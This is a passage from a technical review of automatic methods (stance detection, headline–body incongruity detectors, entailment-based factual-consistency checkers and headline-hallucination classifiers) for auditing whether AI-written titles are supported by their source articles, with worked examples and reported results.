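The drop from translation seems small, but when the first author checked a sample of the reworded FNC-1 texts, only 36% had kept their meaning. Schiller and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT relies mostly on certain words, since it gave much the same answers after most of the texts had changed their meaning. That is plausible, but a bad translation can also spoil a sentence without changing its topic or which side it takes, and then the original label would still be correct. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well stance models handle good paraphrases, which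 an auditor of AI-written titles would need to know. Researchers have tested entailment-based checkers on rewording more carefully.

### What the labels would mean in an audit

Better models would fix many of these mistakes. A current language model would presumably treat "boobs" and "breasts" as synonyms. But even if a system always chose the label a careful person would, an auditor still couldn't tell from its labels whether the article supports the headline.

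The table shows the label a person would probably give the report on coffee and falls for each of the five earlier titles and two worse ones.

| Title | Relation to the report | Likely stance label |
|---|---|---|
| People over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls | Entailed | Agree |
| Researchers studied coffee and older people | Entailed | Agree or discuss |
| People who drank coffee daily had fewer falls | Neutral | Agree |
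| Daily coffee cut falls among people over 60 | Neutral | Agree or discuss |
| 1,120 people over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls | Contradicted | Agree or disagree |
| People over 60 who drank coffee daily had more falls | Contradicted | Disagree |
| Tea drinkers sleep better | Neutral | Unrelated |

The labels "unrelated" and "disagree" identify the gross errors in the last two rows. They would also catch some real errors, such as the Google Discover title that got the US drone ban backwards. An auditor could reasonably treat a title with either label as a failure.

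Stance detection will usually label an exaggerated title "agree", because an article that supports a weaker version of a claim seems to agree with the stronger version too. If a title drops "over 60" from a report's finding, for example, the report still gives a reason to believe the title and none to doubt it.

Slovikovskaya quotes a headline and text from the FNC-1 training data that are labeled "agree." The headline says the singer Robert Plant ripped up an $800 million contract for a Led Zeppelin reunion, while the text says he turned down £500 million to re-form the band. The sums are roughly the same, but turning down an offer is less dramatic than ripping up a contract. "Agree" is a sensible label for a fact-checker who wants to find articles on the same side of a story, but a system trained on such examples will learn to overlook the kind of difference that an auditor is looking for.

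The "discuss" label is useful because it separates a rumor from a headline that states it as fact. In the same example, the text labeled "discuss" says Plant "reportedly" tore up the deal. The label should also catch a headline that says a company committed fraud when the article only reports a former employee's accusation.

However, a system that relies on words like "allegedly" will raise false alarms. An article that fully supports the headline "Former employee accuses company of fraud" will still be full of "alleged" and "said". Science news has the same problem, because reporters attribute nearly everything to researchers. A careful person would compare what the headline and the article each attribute to someone, but a system can assign one of the four labels without showing that it has made this comparison.

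An auditor must also decide whether the "discuss" label counts as a pass. The published results show why this choice matters, if we assume for now that agreeing articles support their headlines and disagreeing ones don't. The RoBERTa figures come from Slovikovskaya's combined test set.

| System | Titles that pass | Share of agreeing pairs passed | Share of disagreeing pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
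| UCL | "Agree" only | 44% | 74% |
| UCL | "Agree" or "discuss" | 93% | 23% |
| RoBERTa | "Agree" only | 71% | 75% |
| RoBERTa | "Agree" or "discuss" | 93% | 56% |

Counting "discuss" as a fail rejects many good titles, especially with the older system, but if it counts as a pass, the check accepts allegations presented as fact and a large share of the headlines that their articles reject. RoBERTa is clearly better, but under the strict rule it still passes a quarter of the disagreeing pairs, about the same share as the UCL system did on a separate test. These rates make both systems look better at detecting overstatement than they are, because they count every exaggerated headline labeled "agree" as a success.

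### Stance labels and AI-written text

No published study seems to have checked stance labels against human judgments of whether a source supports its AI-written title or summary. The closest work uses stance detection for other purposes.

For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), researchers wrote headlines for mock search results on topics such as raw milk. They had OpenAI's o1 model label each headline as advocating the topic, opposing it or neutral. Its labels matched the intended stance for 45 of 48 headlines, and the researchers edited the other three until they matched too. This shows that a language model can recognize a short text's stance, at least when someone wrote the text to take a side, but the model had no source articles to compare the headlines with.

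Vicente, Sepúlveda-Torres and colleagues (2021), in *Can Text Summarization Enhance the Headline Stance Detection Task*, judged headlines against an automatic summary instead of the full article, and several kinds of summary gave better results. This would be risky in an audit, because if the summary drops the same qualification as the headline, the two will agree and the audit will miss the error. *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (2021) also warns that automatic summaries can be noisy.

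*Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) has a language model judge whether a whole article is supportive, neutral or oppositional towards an issue. The model also gets separate stance labels for the headline, opening, conclusion and quotations. An auditor could similarly label a title and its article separately, then flag any title labeled supportive or oppositional when the article is labeled neutral. This might well catch a headline that endorses a policy above a balanced report. It would not help with the coffee titles, because the report, the faithful title and the causal title would probably all be labeled supportive of coffee.

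## Can detectors of headline–body mismatch be used on AI-written titles?

Detectors of headline–body mismatch can find AI-written titles that belong to a different story from the text. They would probably miss most overstatements, because they were trained on examples that researchers made by mixing articles together. General-purpose language models can directly classify a title as misleading, but they do best on titles that people agree about.

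### How a hierarchical encoder scores a headline

The neural network in *Detecting Incongruity Between News Headline and Body Text* learned from 1.7 million Korean news articles, which had an average of about 519 words. Recurrent neural networks, which process a text one word at a time, tend to lose track of early words over that distance. The researchers therefore divided each article into its paragraphs, on average about eight of 62 words each, and built a *hierarchical encoder*, which works first on words and then on paragraphs:

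1. One recurrent network goes through the words of each paragraph, updating a list of numbers (a vector) after every word. The final vector represents the paragraph.
2. Another network goes through the paragraph vectors forwards and backwards. This gives each paragraph a new vector, uₚ, that also reflects the paragraphs around it. The same two networks turn the headline into a vector h.
3. An *attention* step compares each paragraph with the headline and gives it a relevance score, sₚ = v · tanh(A uₚ + B h). It then converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, aₚ = exp(sₚ) / Σ exp(s), where the sum runs over all paragraphs.
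4. The weighted sum of the paragraph vectors, d = Σ aₚuₚ, represents the whole article. A paragraph with a weight of 0.6 counts three times as much as one with a weight of 0.2.
5. The mismatch score is σ(h · M d + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that the headline probably doesn't fit.

The network learns the matrices A, B and M, the vector v, the number b and the parameters of the recurrent networks from labeled examples. No term in these formulas represents a claim, a cause or a hedge, so what the score measures depends on which pairs the researchers labeled as mismatched.

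They also tried scoring each paragraph against the headline separately and using the highest score as the article's score. This *independent paragraph* method flags a headline as mismatched if even one paragraph seems out of place.

### Honest headlines above altered articles

Labeling a million headlines by hand would have been impractical, so the researchers created mismatched examples themselves. They collected nearly everything that South Korean news outlets published from January 2016 to October 2017. To make a mismatched example, they kept an article's headline and inserted one or more paragraphs from another article into the body, keeping the inserted text below half of the total. The matched examples were unaltered articles.

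*BaitWatcher* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by much of the same team, explains that the inserted paragraphs came from articles on similar topics, for instance in the same news category. This made the task harder because the network could not rely on obvious changes of topic, such as a sports paragraph in a story about banking.

The method produces plenty of data in any language, but its labels are unsuitable for auditing titles. A typical mismatched example pairs an accurate headline with a body containing text that doesn't belong there, while a matched example keeps whatever headline an editor published, including any exaggeration. The researchers removed some suspicious articles by searching for advertising phrases, and annotators checked 1,000 examples. Still, an ordinary headline that presented a correlation as a cause could easily have stayed in the data as a good match.

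The table applies this to the invented report on coffee and falls. Its verdicts are predictions based on the training data, not outputs of the detector.

| Title | Text below it | Supported? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls | The report | Yes | Match |
| Daily coffee cut falls among people over 60 | The report | No | Match |
| People who drank coffee daily had fewer falls | The report | No | Match |
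| 1,120 people over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls | The report | No | Match |
| Tea drinkers sleep better | The report | No | Mismatch |
| People over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls | The report, plus a paragraph about coffee prices | Yes | Mismatch |

The detector would probably accept the causal title because the whole report is about coffee, falls and older people. It would probably reject the faithful title in the last row because of the paragraph on coffee prices. Scoring the paragraphs separately wouldn't help, since overstating a title doesn't make any paragraph of the article seem unrelated to it.

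An AI system that writes a title from an article will rarely get the topic wrong. The detector could catch a software fault that attached a title to the wrong article. It would probably miss a title like "US reverses foreign drone ban" above a story that reports the opposite, because the title and the story use similar words.

Changing the headlines instead of the bodies would make better training data. Park and colleagues suggested building an AI system to write headlines that don't fit their articles, and other researchers have since trained detectors on generated headlines.

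### Results on real news

The hierarchical encoder correctly classified 90.4% of 100,000 test articles made in the same way as the training data. A simpler recurrent network reached 84.5%, and decision trees with features like those of the Fake News Challenge winner reached 67.7%. Scoring paragraphs separately lowered the hierarchical encoder's accuracy to 89.5%, but the chance that it would score a random altered article higher than a random intact one rose from 95.9% to 97.7%.

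These figures measure how well the network detects inserted paragraphs. To see whether it could find headlines that were actually misleading, the researchers ran it on 232,261 new articles from early 2018. Random samples contained too few incongruent headlines for an evaluation, so the researchers checked the highest-scoring articles by hand. All of the top 25 had incongruent headlines, as did 82% of the top 250.

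That is better than one might expect from the training data, and the paper's main example suggests a reason. In it, the headline "You Wouldn't Believe What Happens If You Do Yoga" appears above an advertisement for a beginners' yoga course. Text that doesn't cover what its headline promised resembles an article with paragraphs inserted from elsewhere, so the detector may recognize this kind of bait even when both parts mention yoga.

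But the top 250 were only about 0.1% of the articles, and the check did not measure how many misleading headlines scored lower. A detector could pass it while missing every exaggerated headline about a scientific study. Lowering the threshold to catch more would also produce more false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of sound headlines, roughly in line with its accuracy on the test set, there would be about 23,000 false alarms in this collection.

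The researchers also asked 100 crowd workers about high-scoring articles from two outlets with poor reputations, one conservative and one liberal. The workers tended to agree that the headlines were incongruent, although liberal workers were more lenient toward the liberal outlet. Their agreement is weak support for the detector, because they might have found fault with many headlines from such outlets, and the survey covered only high-scoring articles.

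Park and colleagues put the detector into BaitWatcher, a browser extension that shows a headline's mismatch score when a reader moves the mouse over it. Fourteen people in their twenties each used it for 30 minutes on a news portal and were then interviewed. Ten said the scores had affected which articles they chose to read. However, three said that high scores drew them to headlines because they wanted to inspect the articles. Some also wondered why a headline had a high score, but the network could not provide a reason. The study had no comparison group and didn't test whether readers came away with more accurate beliefs.

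### Scoring AI-written headlines

Some researchers have used similar classifiers on generated headlines. *On the interaction of automatic evaluation and task framing* (2021) evaluated headlines that a system had rewritten in the style of a different news source. One classifier compared each new headline with the original, and another checked whether the new headline was appropriate for the article.

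GATTINA is a larger test, in which language models write headlines in Italian. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) describes its 30,461 articles with human-written headlines, taken from the science section of the news agency ANSA and from the outlet Galileo. Four models wrote new headlines. A classifier trained to separate coherent from incoherent headline–article pairs then judged whether each headline belonged to its article.

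Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.686, Llama 3.1 8B 0.683, Minerva 7B 0.654 and Anita 8B 0.615. Nissim and colleagues describe the score as a measure of relevance. A headline can be highly relevant while claiming far too much, so these scores don't mean that about two thirds of the headlines were faithful. Nissim and colleagues list no score for the original headlines, so it is unclear whether journalists would score higher than 0.686 with the same classifier.

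Two professional journalists examined a small sample of the generated headlines and found that the models tended to favor definitive phrasing, leaving less room for ambiguity than editors' headlines did. For an article about the role of superspreading events in the pandemic, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a headline announcing the discovery of the "real" cause of the coronavirus's spread. The journalists called this potentially dangerous and noted that the article contained no such statement. A relevance score could easily hide such problems, since this model's score was almost the highest of the four.

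Other headlines misrepresented how well things had gone. Minerva generated a headline describing a Japanese moon landing as half a success, which did not reflect the article. For an article about double-digit growth in Italian biotechnology, Llama 3.1 70B generated a headline warning that Italy risked falling behind.

The journalists did not always prefer the human headline. They liked Llama 3.1 70B's headline that the gene-editing technique CRISPR could increase the risk of cancer better than ANSA's, which began with "perhaps". The model's headline also kept the uncertainty. The sample was too small to show how often models do this, and all four models tested are now old. Testing the classifier itself would require comparing its scores with people's judgments of the same headlines, including some that are on topic but claim too much.

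### Asking a language model whether a headline misleads

A general-purpose language model can compare a headline with its article without training on artificial mismatches. Rony, Haque and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested this on 60 articles about health, science, technology and business. Three annotators judged whether each headline was misleading, and ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini classified the same headlines and gave explanations.

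The table shows how many headlines each model called misleading.

| Annotators who found the headline misleading | Headlines | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 21 | 6 | 1 |
| One | 10 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 9 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| All three | 18 | 17 | 11 | 15 |

ChatGPT-3.5 labeled nearly every headline misleading, so the 17 it flagged among the clearest cases are little evidence that it distinguishes misleading headlines from accurate ones. ChatGPT-4 flagged 83% of the headlines that all three annotators found misleading, 33% of those that two did, 20% of those that one did, and 4% of those that none did.

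ChatGPT-4's accuracy depends on how many annotators must object before a headline counts as misleading. Rony and colleagues required only one, which made 37 headlines misleading. ChatGPT-4 caught 20 of them, for a catch rate of 54%, and had a keep rate of 96% and an accuracy of 70%. If two annotators had to object, its accuracy would be 80%. The paper reports 88%, which doesn't follow from these counts under either rule. It would fit a split of 26 misleading and 34 sound headlines, but the paper describes 37 and 23.

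ChatGPT-4's low rate on disputed headlines isn't necessarily a failure, because when only one of three people objects to a headline, a model that accepts it agrees with the majority. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies and similarly found that language models agreed with people more where people agreed with one another. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous texts or rules, and proposes using disagreement between models as a sign of ambiguity. This could help an auditor decide which titles a person should check, although models with the same blind spot would agree with one another and still be wrong.

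"Misleading" is also a broader category than overstatement. Rony and colleagues give the example "Hot tea linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer". They consider this headline misleading because the article said that any very hot drink could carry the risk, so readers might switch to equally hot coffee. The headline claims less than the article does. An auditor looking for overstatements would have to ask about them specifically.

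In a later dissertation, *When News Headlines Go Wrong*, Rony (2025) had six professional journalists rate the models' explanations for 15 of the headlines. The explanations matched human reasoning well when the annotators had agreed, but in ambiguous cases they often failed to show the different ways readers could interpret a headline. An editor who relied on them might therefore get a confident reason for one reading of an ambiguous headline, when it would be most useful to know about the other.

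### Titles that leave out too much

To detect misleading omissions, Li and colleagues compared what a reader would understand from a news preview with what the reader would understand from the full article. They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to simulate the reader:

1. The model gets only the headline and image, and describes what seems to have happened and what it implies.
2. It gets the full article and answers the same questions.
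3. It compares the two answers. The preview is misleading if the article significantly corrects, restricts or overturns the first impression, for example of an event's cause, its severity or who was responsible. If the article only adds detail, the preview passes.

This comparison is better suited to detecting overstatement than the search for foreign paragraphs is. A reader of the causal coffee title would believe that coffee prevents falls, and the report's caution would restrict that belief. The vague title, "Researchers studied coffee and older people", would pass because the report only adds detail. However, the result depends on what a language model assumes a reader would infer.

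Gemini 2.5 Pro independently labeled the same previews, and Li and colleagues kept only the ones on which the two models agreed, over 84% of the total. Human annotators confirmed about 94% of the labels in the test set. The benchmark therefore has reliable labels but leaves out many of the borderline cases an auditor would meet.

The table gives results for some of the open models that Li and colleagues tested. OMGuard is their own system, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that they trained on 5,000 previews with both simulated readings and an explanation of each verdict.

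| Model | Catch rate | Keep rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 95% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71% | 68% | 69.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79% | 60% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 96% | 86% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 84% | 86% |
| OMGuard without the image | 82% | 91% | 86.5% |

The two "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, caught far more misleading previews than the ordinary 8B model, but they also rejected many more sound ones, so their balanced accuracy was hardly better. The last row shows that removing images lowered the catch rate but raised the keep rate by slightly more. Li and colleagues conclude from this row that images are essential for reliable detection, but I find the result encouraging for audits of titles that have no image.

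Applying these rates to AI-written headlines is a problem because many of the benchmark's "headlines" seem to be photo captions. One reads "Members of the Turkish military stand guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square", while the article is about a failed coup in which more than 265 people died. Another describes Bernie Sanders campaigning in South Carolina, while the article is about both parties' anger at Wall Street. The previews come from VisualNews, a dataset for captioning news photos. A caption only has to describe its picture, so it naturally leaves out most of the story. This may partly explain why missing background accounted for about two thirds of the misleading previews. An AI system that summarizes an article in a title would probably omit background less often and make other mistakes more often.

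Li and colleagues also tested whether models could repair a headline by rewriting it with at most three extra words. They counted a repair as successful if their original labeling method no longer classed the preview as misleading, and people agreed with that method on 95% of a sample of 100 corrections. GPT-5 fixed 78% of the 500 misleading test previews when it was free to change the style and 54% when it had to preserve it. The other models then tried the 265 previews that GPT-5 had fixed both ways. With freedom to change the style and an explanation of what was wrong, Qwen3-VL-8B fixed 88% of them. When it had to find the fault itself, it fixed 27%, compared with 75% for OMGuard. When a model was told that a preview was misleading but not why, the success rate was 17%, so an auditor who wants titles corrected should pass on the reason for each flag.

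Rony tested whether corrected headlines attract fewer readers, as publishers might fear, by showing 399 people either misleading headlines or versions corrected by restoring context, adding uncertainty or removing emotional language. The corrections didn't significantly reduce people's stated interest in reading or sharing the articles, or how often they picked the headline from a set of four. But each group had only 62 to 70 people, so the experiment could have missed a small loss of interest. Removing emotional language made headlines much more credible, while restoring context, which is what most of Li and colleagues' previews needed, made little difference to credibility.

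## How do entailment-based checkers decide whether a source supports a claim?

An entailment-based checker estimates the probability that the source entails a claim, and accepts the claim if that probability is above a chosen cutoff. The main difficulty is the length of the source. Most entailment datasets pair one sentence with another, like the photo captions that Bowman and colleagues used, but the source of a title can run to many pages.

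An entailment model can miss an unsupported claim even when the source is short. In an example from *SummaC*, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence. Earlier researchers who used entailment models on whole documents got an accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing.

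### Comparing sentences with sentences

SummaC's solution, published in 2021, was to give the model only what it had learned to handle:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Run the entailment model on every pair of a source sentence and a summary sentence. This gives a table of probabilities with one row per source sentence and one column per summary sentence.
3. Keep the highest number in each column, which is the strongest support that any one source sentence gives to that summary sentence.
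4. Average these numbers to get the summary's score.

In the example above, the highest numbers were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the score fell from 0.91 to 0.67 and the third sentence stood out as the problem. With one entailment model, comparing sentences instead of whole texts raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%.

The next table applies the method to three titles for the report on coffee and falls. The probabilities are made up.

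| Sentence in the report | Faithful title | Causal title | Title with the wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 people over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| The study's design cannot show whether coffee was the cause | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the checker accepts the causal title. A better entailment model would have given the first pair a lower score, because coffee drinkers having fewer falls doesn't establish that coffee prevents falls. But the checker also ignores the report's warning against this mistake in its second sentence, because a source sentence only affects the result if it has the highest score in its column. Even if the report had said outright that coffee was not the cause, the causal title would still get 0.62.

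Averaging sentence scores can also let a longer summary pass when one of its sentences is wrong. If these three titles were the sentences of one summary, the summary would score 0.54 and pass despite the wrong number. Titles usually avoid this problem because they have only one sentence.

The SummaC researchers also built a version that depends less on the single highest score. It counts how many of a summary sentence's scores fall into each of 50 equal ranges, then combines the counts using 50 weights learned from 10,000 artificial examples. This raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%, but the method would still miss the caution in the coffee report. It uses only entailment probabilities, so a sentence that undercuts the title falls into the same lowest range as an unrelated sentence. Adding the model's contradiction probabilities did not help on the SummaC benchmark (74.0%).

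### Larger chunks and the maximum rule

Comparing single sentences fails when a summary sentence combines facts from two places, a weakness that the SummaC researchers acknowledged. AlignScore, a checker from 2023, compares each summary sentence with larger pieces of the source. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe how it works:

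1. Split the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the summary into sentences.
2. For every chunk and summary sentence, calculate the probabilities that the sentence is aligned with the chunk, contradicts it or is neutral.
3. Keep each summary sentence's highest "aligned" probability, and average these.

AlignScore's developers trained its model, RoBERTa, on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase detection and summarization. RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens at once. The same team, Zha, Yang and colleagues, explain in a follow-up paper, *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023), that they split long sources because cutting off the excess could lose important information. *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) describes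 a version with overlapping chunks, which are less likely to separate two sentences that belong together.

SummaC's simpler version and AlignScore both use what one can call the maximum-over-chunks rule. For a source D with chunks d₁, d₂, … and a claim c, the score is

S(D, c) = maxᵢ f(dᵢ, c),

where f is the model's probability that a chunk entails the claim. In SummaC, each chunk is one sentence.

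Zha and colleagues justify giving each sentence the score of its best chunk on the grounds that summaries tend to consist of short, self-contained sentences, which one chunk should be enough to support. This assumption often fails for titles of long texts. Suppose a research paper gives its participants' ages on page 2 and reports on page 9 that the coffee drinkers had fewer falls. "People over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls" is a faithful title, but no chunk supports all of it. If the chunk from page 2 scores 0.05 and the one from page 9 scores 0.40, the title gets 0.40 and fails. If the writer drops "over 60", the title overstates the finding but passes, because page 9 alone seems to support it.

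The rule can also be too lenient with long sources. An extra chunk can raise a claim's score but never lower it, so every chunk is another chance for a false match. If each irrelevant chunk had a 1% chance of scoring above the cutoff, independently of the others, an unsupported title would pass 18% of the time against a 20-chunk source.

Wang and colleagues found that AlignScore's model gave a score of 0.965 to a claim that misspelled Marie Louise as "Mari Louze", but only 0.02 to a correct claim that wrote 2,000 feet without the comma. They built a better checker by cleaning the training data, using only about a tenth of it, and adding artificial examples with altered names and numbers.

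### Training on claims that need several facts

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, thought the main problem was the training data, which rarely required a model to check several facts or combine sentences. They gave the example of an interview about airlines that blame delays on weather and labor problems. The summary said that experts disagreed with the airlines. The guest did say "I believe those are in their control", but then conceded that the weather was not and held the airlines responsible only for labor. A checker has to consider both sentences, because the second removes the support that the first gives to the summary's claim about the weather.

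The researchers had language models create training examples of this kind:

1. Take a claim that a person wrote, and have GPT-3.5 split it into single facts.
2. Have GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that establish it together but not separately. For the fact that a study's participants were over 60, these might be "All the participants lived at Elm House" and "Elm House accepts only people over 60."
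3. Have GPT-4 write a document that includes all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. Have GPT-4 write the document again without one of the sentences. If the missing fact can't be worked out from the rest, this document doesn't support the claim.
5. Pair both documents with shorter claims made from some of the facts. The second document still supports those that don't need the missing fact.

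A second method started from real documents. GPT-4 summarized a passage in one sentence, and the researchers removed the passage's sentences one at a time and had GPT-4 judge which facts in the summary still had support. In both methods, nearly identical documents can have opposite labels, so a model can't do well just by checking whether the claim and document share a topic.

The two methods produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, choosing ones that an earlier model had got wrong, and merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, "unsupported". The resulting checker had 770 million parameters and came close to GPT-4's accuracy at less than 1/400 of the cost.

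Without the artificial examples, balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9% with a fixed cutoff of 0.5. Much of that loss came from the cutoff, since the difference was only 6 points when each dataset had its own. The improvement at a fixed cutoff is still useful for an auditor, who may have no labeled titles for choosing one. When three of the researchers checked 80 of the training labels, however, they agreed with only about four in five. Many of the disputes were about how much a reader may reasonably infer, which is often the question with an overstated title too.

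When a claim has several source documents, MiniCheck still uses the maximum rule, accepting the claim if any one document supports it. Tang and colleagues note that their benchmark doesn't require combining evidence from distant parts of a text, so the results don't show how well MiniCheck would handle the paper with ages on page 2 and falls on page 9.

*FISCAL* (Sharma, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to finance by training a larger MiniCheck model, with 7 billion parameters, on 14,304 artificial examples about financial figures. The model outputs a single token, "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" is the score. Training raised its accuracy from 72% to 87% on test examples made the same way as the training examples, but only from 69% to 76% on an outside dataset of financial claims.

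### Splitting a title into single claims

A checker can also split each sentence into single facts, check them separately, and accept the sentence only if every fact passes. Tang and colleagues tested this and found no consistent benefit. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points for GPT-4 and 1.1 for AlignScore, but fell by 1.4 for their own best model and 3.3 for SummaC's trained version. Splitting sentences also required two to four times as much computation.

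Splitting might not help, partly because it gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a checker had a keep rate of 89% and a catch rate of 67% for every fact, like the models that Hobbs and Hinson measured, and its mistakes were independent. A faithful title with three facts would pass only 70% of the time (0.89³). If one of the three facts were unsupported, the checker would flag the title 74% of the time, sometimes for the wrong reason. Balanced accuracy would fall from 78% to 72%. In practice, single facts are probably easier to check than whole sentences, which would offset some of this loss.

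The main benefit of checking each part of a title separately is that an editor can see which part failed. This works well for titles that list separate facts, such as "Study of 1,120 people over 60 links coffee to fewer falls", where the checker could reject the figure of 1,120 and accept the rest.

Most titles are harder to split because their meaning depends on how the parts fit together. The faithful coffee title could become "the people were over 60" and "people who drank coffee daily had fewer falls". The second part drops the population, so a strict checker would reject a faithful title for an overstatement that splitting introduced. Splitting can also remove a real overstatement. If "Daily coffee cut falls among people over 60" becomes "people over 60 drank coffee daily" and "they had fewer falls", the report supports both parts, but the causal claim is lost. For a one-line title,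 it seems safer to check the whole title first and split it only to explain a rejection.

### ExHalder, a checker for generated headlines

Two projects by Google researchers focused on machine-written headlines. The first, *Why is this misleading?* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), collected 6,270 pairs of an article and a headline written by NHNet, a headline generator. Three people with journalism degrees rated each pair, and the majority found that the article didn't support the headline in 1,934 cases, or 31%.

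That is a small dataset for training a large model, so the researchers also used existing entailment datasets in which people had explained their answers. Their system, ExHalder, has three components, each based on the 11-billion-parameter model T5:

- The reasoning classifier takes a headline and an article, and outputs a verdict followed by an explanation.
- The explainer takes the headline, the article and the correct verdict, and outputs an explanation of that verdict.
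- The hinted classifier takes the headline, the article and an explanation, and outputs only a verdict.

The researchers first trained all three components on the entailment datasets. The explainer then generated extra explanations for the same examples, which gave the two classifiers more training data. Finally, the researchers trained the components on 5,190 of the headline pairs.

To check a new headline, the reasoning classifier produces a verdict and an explanation. The hinted classifier uses that explanation to produce a second verdict, and the system averages the probabilities from the two verdicts. Because the second verdict depends on the first classifier's explanation, a convincing but wrong explanation could mislead the hinted classifier.

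On 731 test pairs, ExHalder's accuracy was 84.5%. It caught 67% of the unsupported headlines, and 83% of the headlines it flagged were unsupported. These figures imply that it kept about 93% of the supported headlines, for a balanced accuracy of about 80%. Plain T5, trained only on the headline pairs, had an accuracy of 82.4% and also caught 67% of the unsupported headlines, but only 76% of its flags were right. The entailment data and explanations therefore reduced false alarms but hardly helped ExHalder catch more unsupported headlines.

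The explanations could also reveal raters' mistakes. According to one headline, SpaceX was delaying a launch of Starlink satellites, but the article was about a delay in selling Starlink shares to the public. The raters had accepted the headline, while ExHalder rejected it because it left out the share sale. In another case, ExHalder wrongly rejected a headline about a lockdown "till March 31" because the article used the phrase "March end", but the explanation made this error easy to spot.

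### Seven kinds of headline error

The second project, *Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection*, produced a dataset of 11,469 headlines in English, Spanish, German, French and Portuguese. These headlines also came from NHNet. Raters with journalism degrees first judged whether the article supported the headline, contradicted it or did neither. They then classified any errors using seven more specific labels.

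| Label | Generated headline | What the article says |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: extra information | Meghan McCain criticizes vaccine | She defended her stance on the vaccine, but the article doesn't say what it was |
| Neutral: missing information | Comcast to increase internet fees | Only heavy users will pay more |
| Neutral: off topic | Meghan Markle holds Archie in South Africa | She visited a girls' club |
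| Neutral: other | School closings in Danville | A school in Jackson County is closing |
| Contradictory: opinion as fact | Apple to launch with iPad Air | A new iPad Air is rumored |
| Contradictory: wrong number | Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos sells $1.9 billion in shares | He sold $3.1 billion |
| Contradictory: other | Auburn loss to Tulane | Auburn won |

The "missing information" label covers overstatements made by dropping a qualifier. Leaving out "heavy users" turns a charge for some customers into a charge for everyone, and leaving out "over 60" extends the coffee finding to all ages. There is no separate label for presenting a correlation as a cause, but that error would probably count as extra information.

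The line between neutral and contradictory is partly a convention. Suppose a source reports a rumor that Apple will launch an iPad, and the headline states the launch as fact. By the usual definition of entailment, the headline is neutral because the rumor could turn out to be true, but the dataset labels it contradictory. A checker that answers "neutral" could therefore be marked wrong even though it correctly recognized that the source doesn't support the headline.

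The first two raters agreed on the three main labels for 74.3% of the headlines. Two more raters examined the rest, and the researchers kept only headlines on which a majority agreed. The published dataset therefore lacks some of the most disputed cases, which an auditor would still have to decide.

The best checker was a 13-billion-parameter version of the multilingual model mT5. Its training data combined entailment datasets with about 8,500 of the headlines and the raters' explanations. It chose the right main label for 74.3% of 3,000 test headlines. It scored 67.5% on the specific labels, with partial credit when a headline had several.

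The smallest model had an accuracy of 63.7% and a weighted F1 score of 49.57%. A model would get exactly these scores by answering "supported" every time if 63.7% of the test headlines were supported. The best model was therefore only about 11 points more accurate than accepting every headline. Language models given only a few examples in their prompts did worse than the best model, with Google's PaLM 2 reaching 67.0% and GPT-4 reaching 65.9%.

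These models and the headline generator are now old, and current AI systems are unlikely to report that the winning team lost. In a small test of other generators, the researchers had PaLM 2 and GPT-4 write new headlines for 25 of the test articles, deliberately including the same kinds of error as the originals. The mT5 checker was 64% accurate on these headlines.

### Checkers that name the error and correct it

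Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, trained models with 8 billion parameters to do more of a human fact-checker's job. For each sentence of a summary, the checker lists the relevant source sentences, names the type of error if there is one, explains it and writes a correction. There are six types:

- predicate errors, in what happened or how things are related
- entity errors, in who or what was involved
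- circumstance errors, such as a wrong time or place
- co-reference errors, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person
- discourse link errors, such as reversing cause and effect
- extrinsic errors, which add information from outside the source

Language models made the training examples by writing accurate summaries of articles and then inserting errors of a chosen type. Two of these types produce overstatements. One presents a forecast as fact, for instance by changing "the company forecast growth" to "the company grew". The other shortens a precise phrase until its meaning changes, for instance by cutting "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". Neither presents a correlation as a cause. Bai and colleagues also say that the language models had trouble telling incomplete statements from legitimate simplifications, which is a serious limitation for checking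 titles because every title simplifies.

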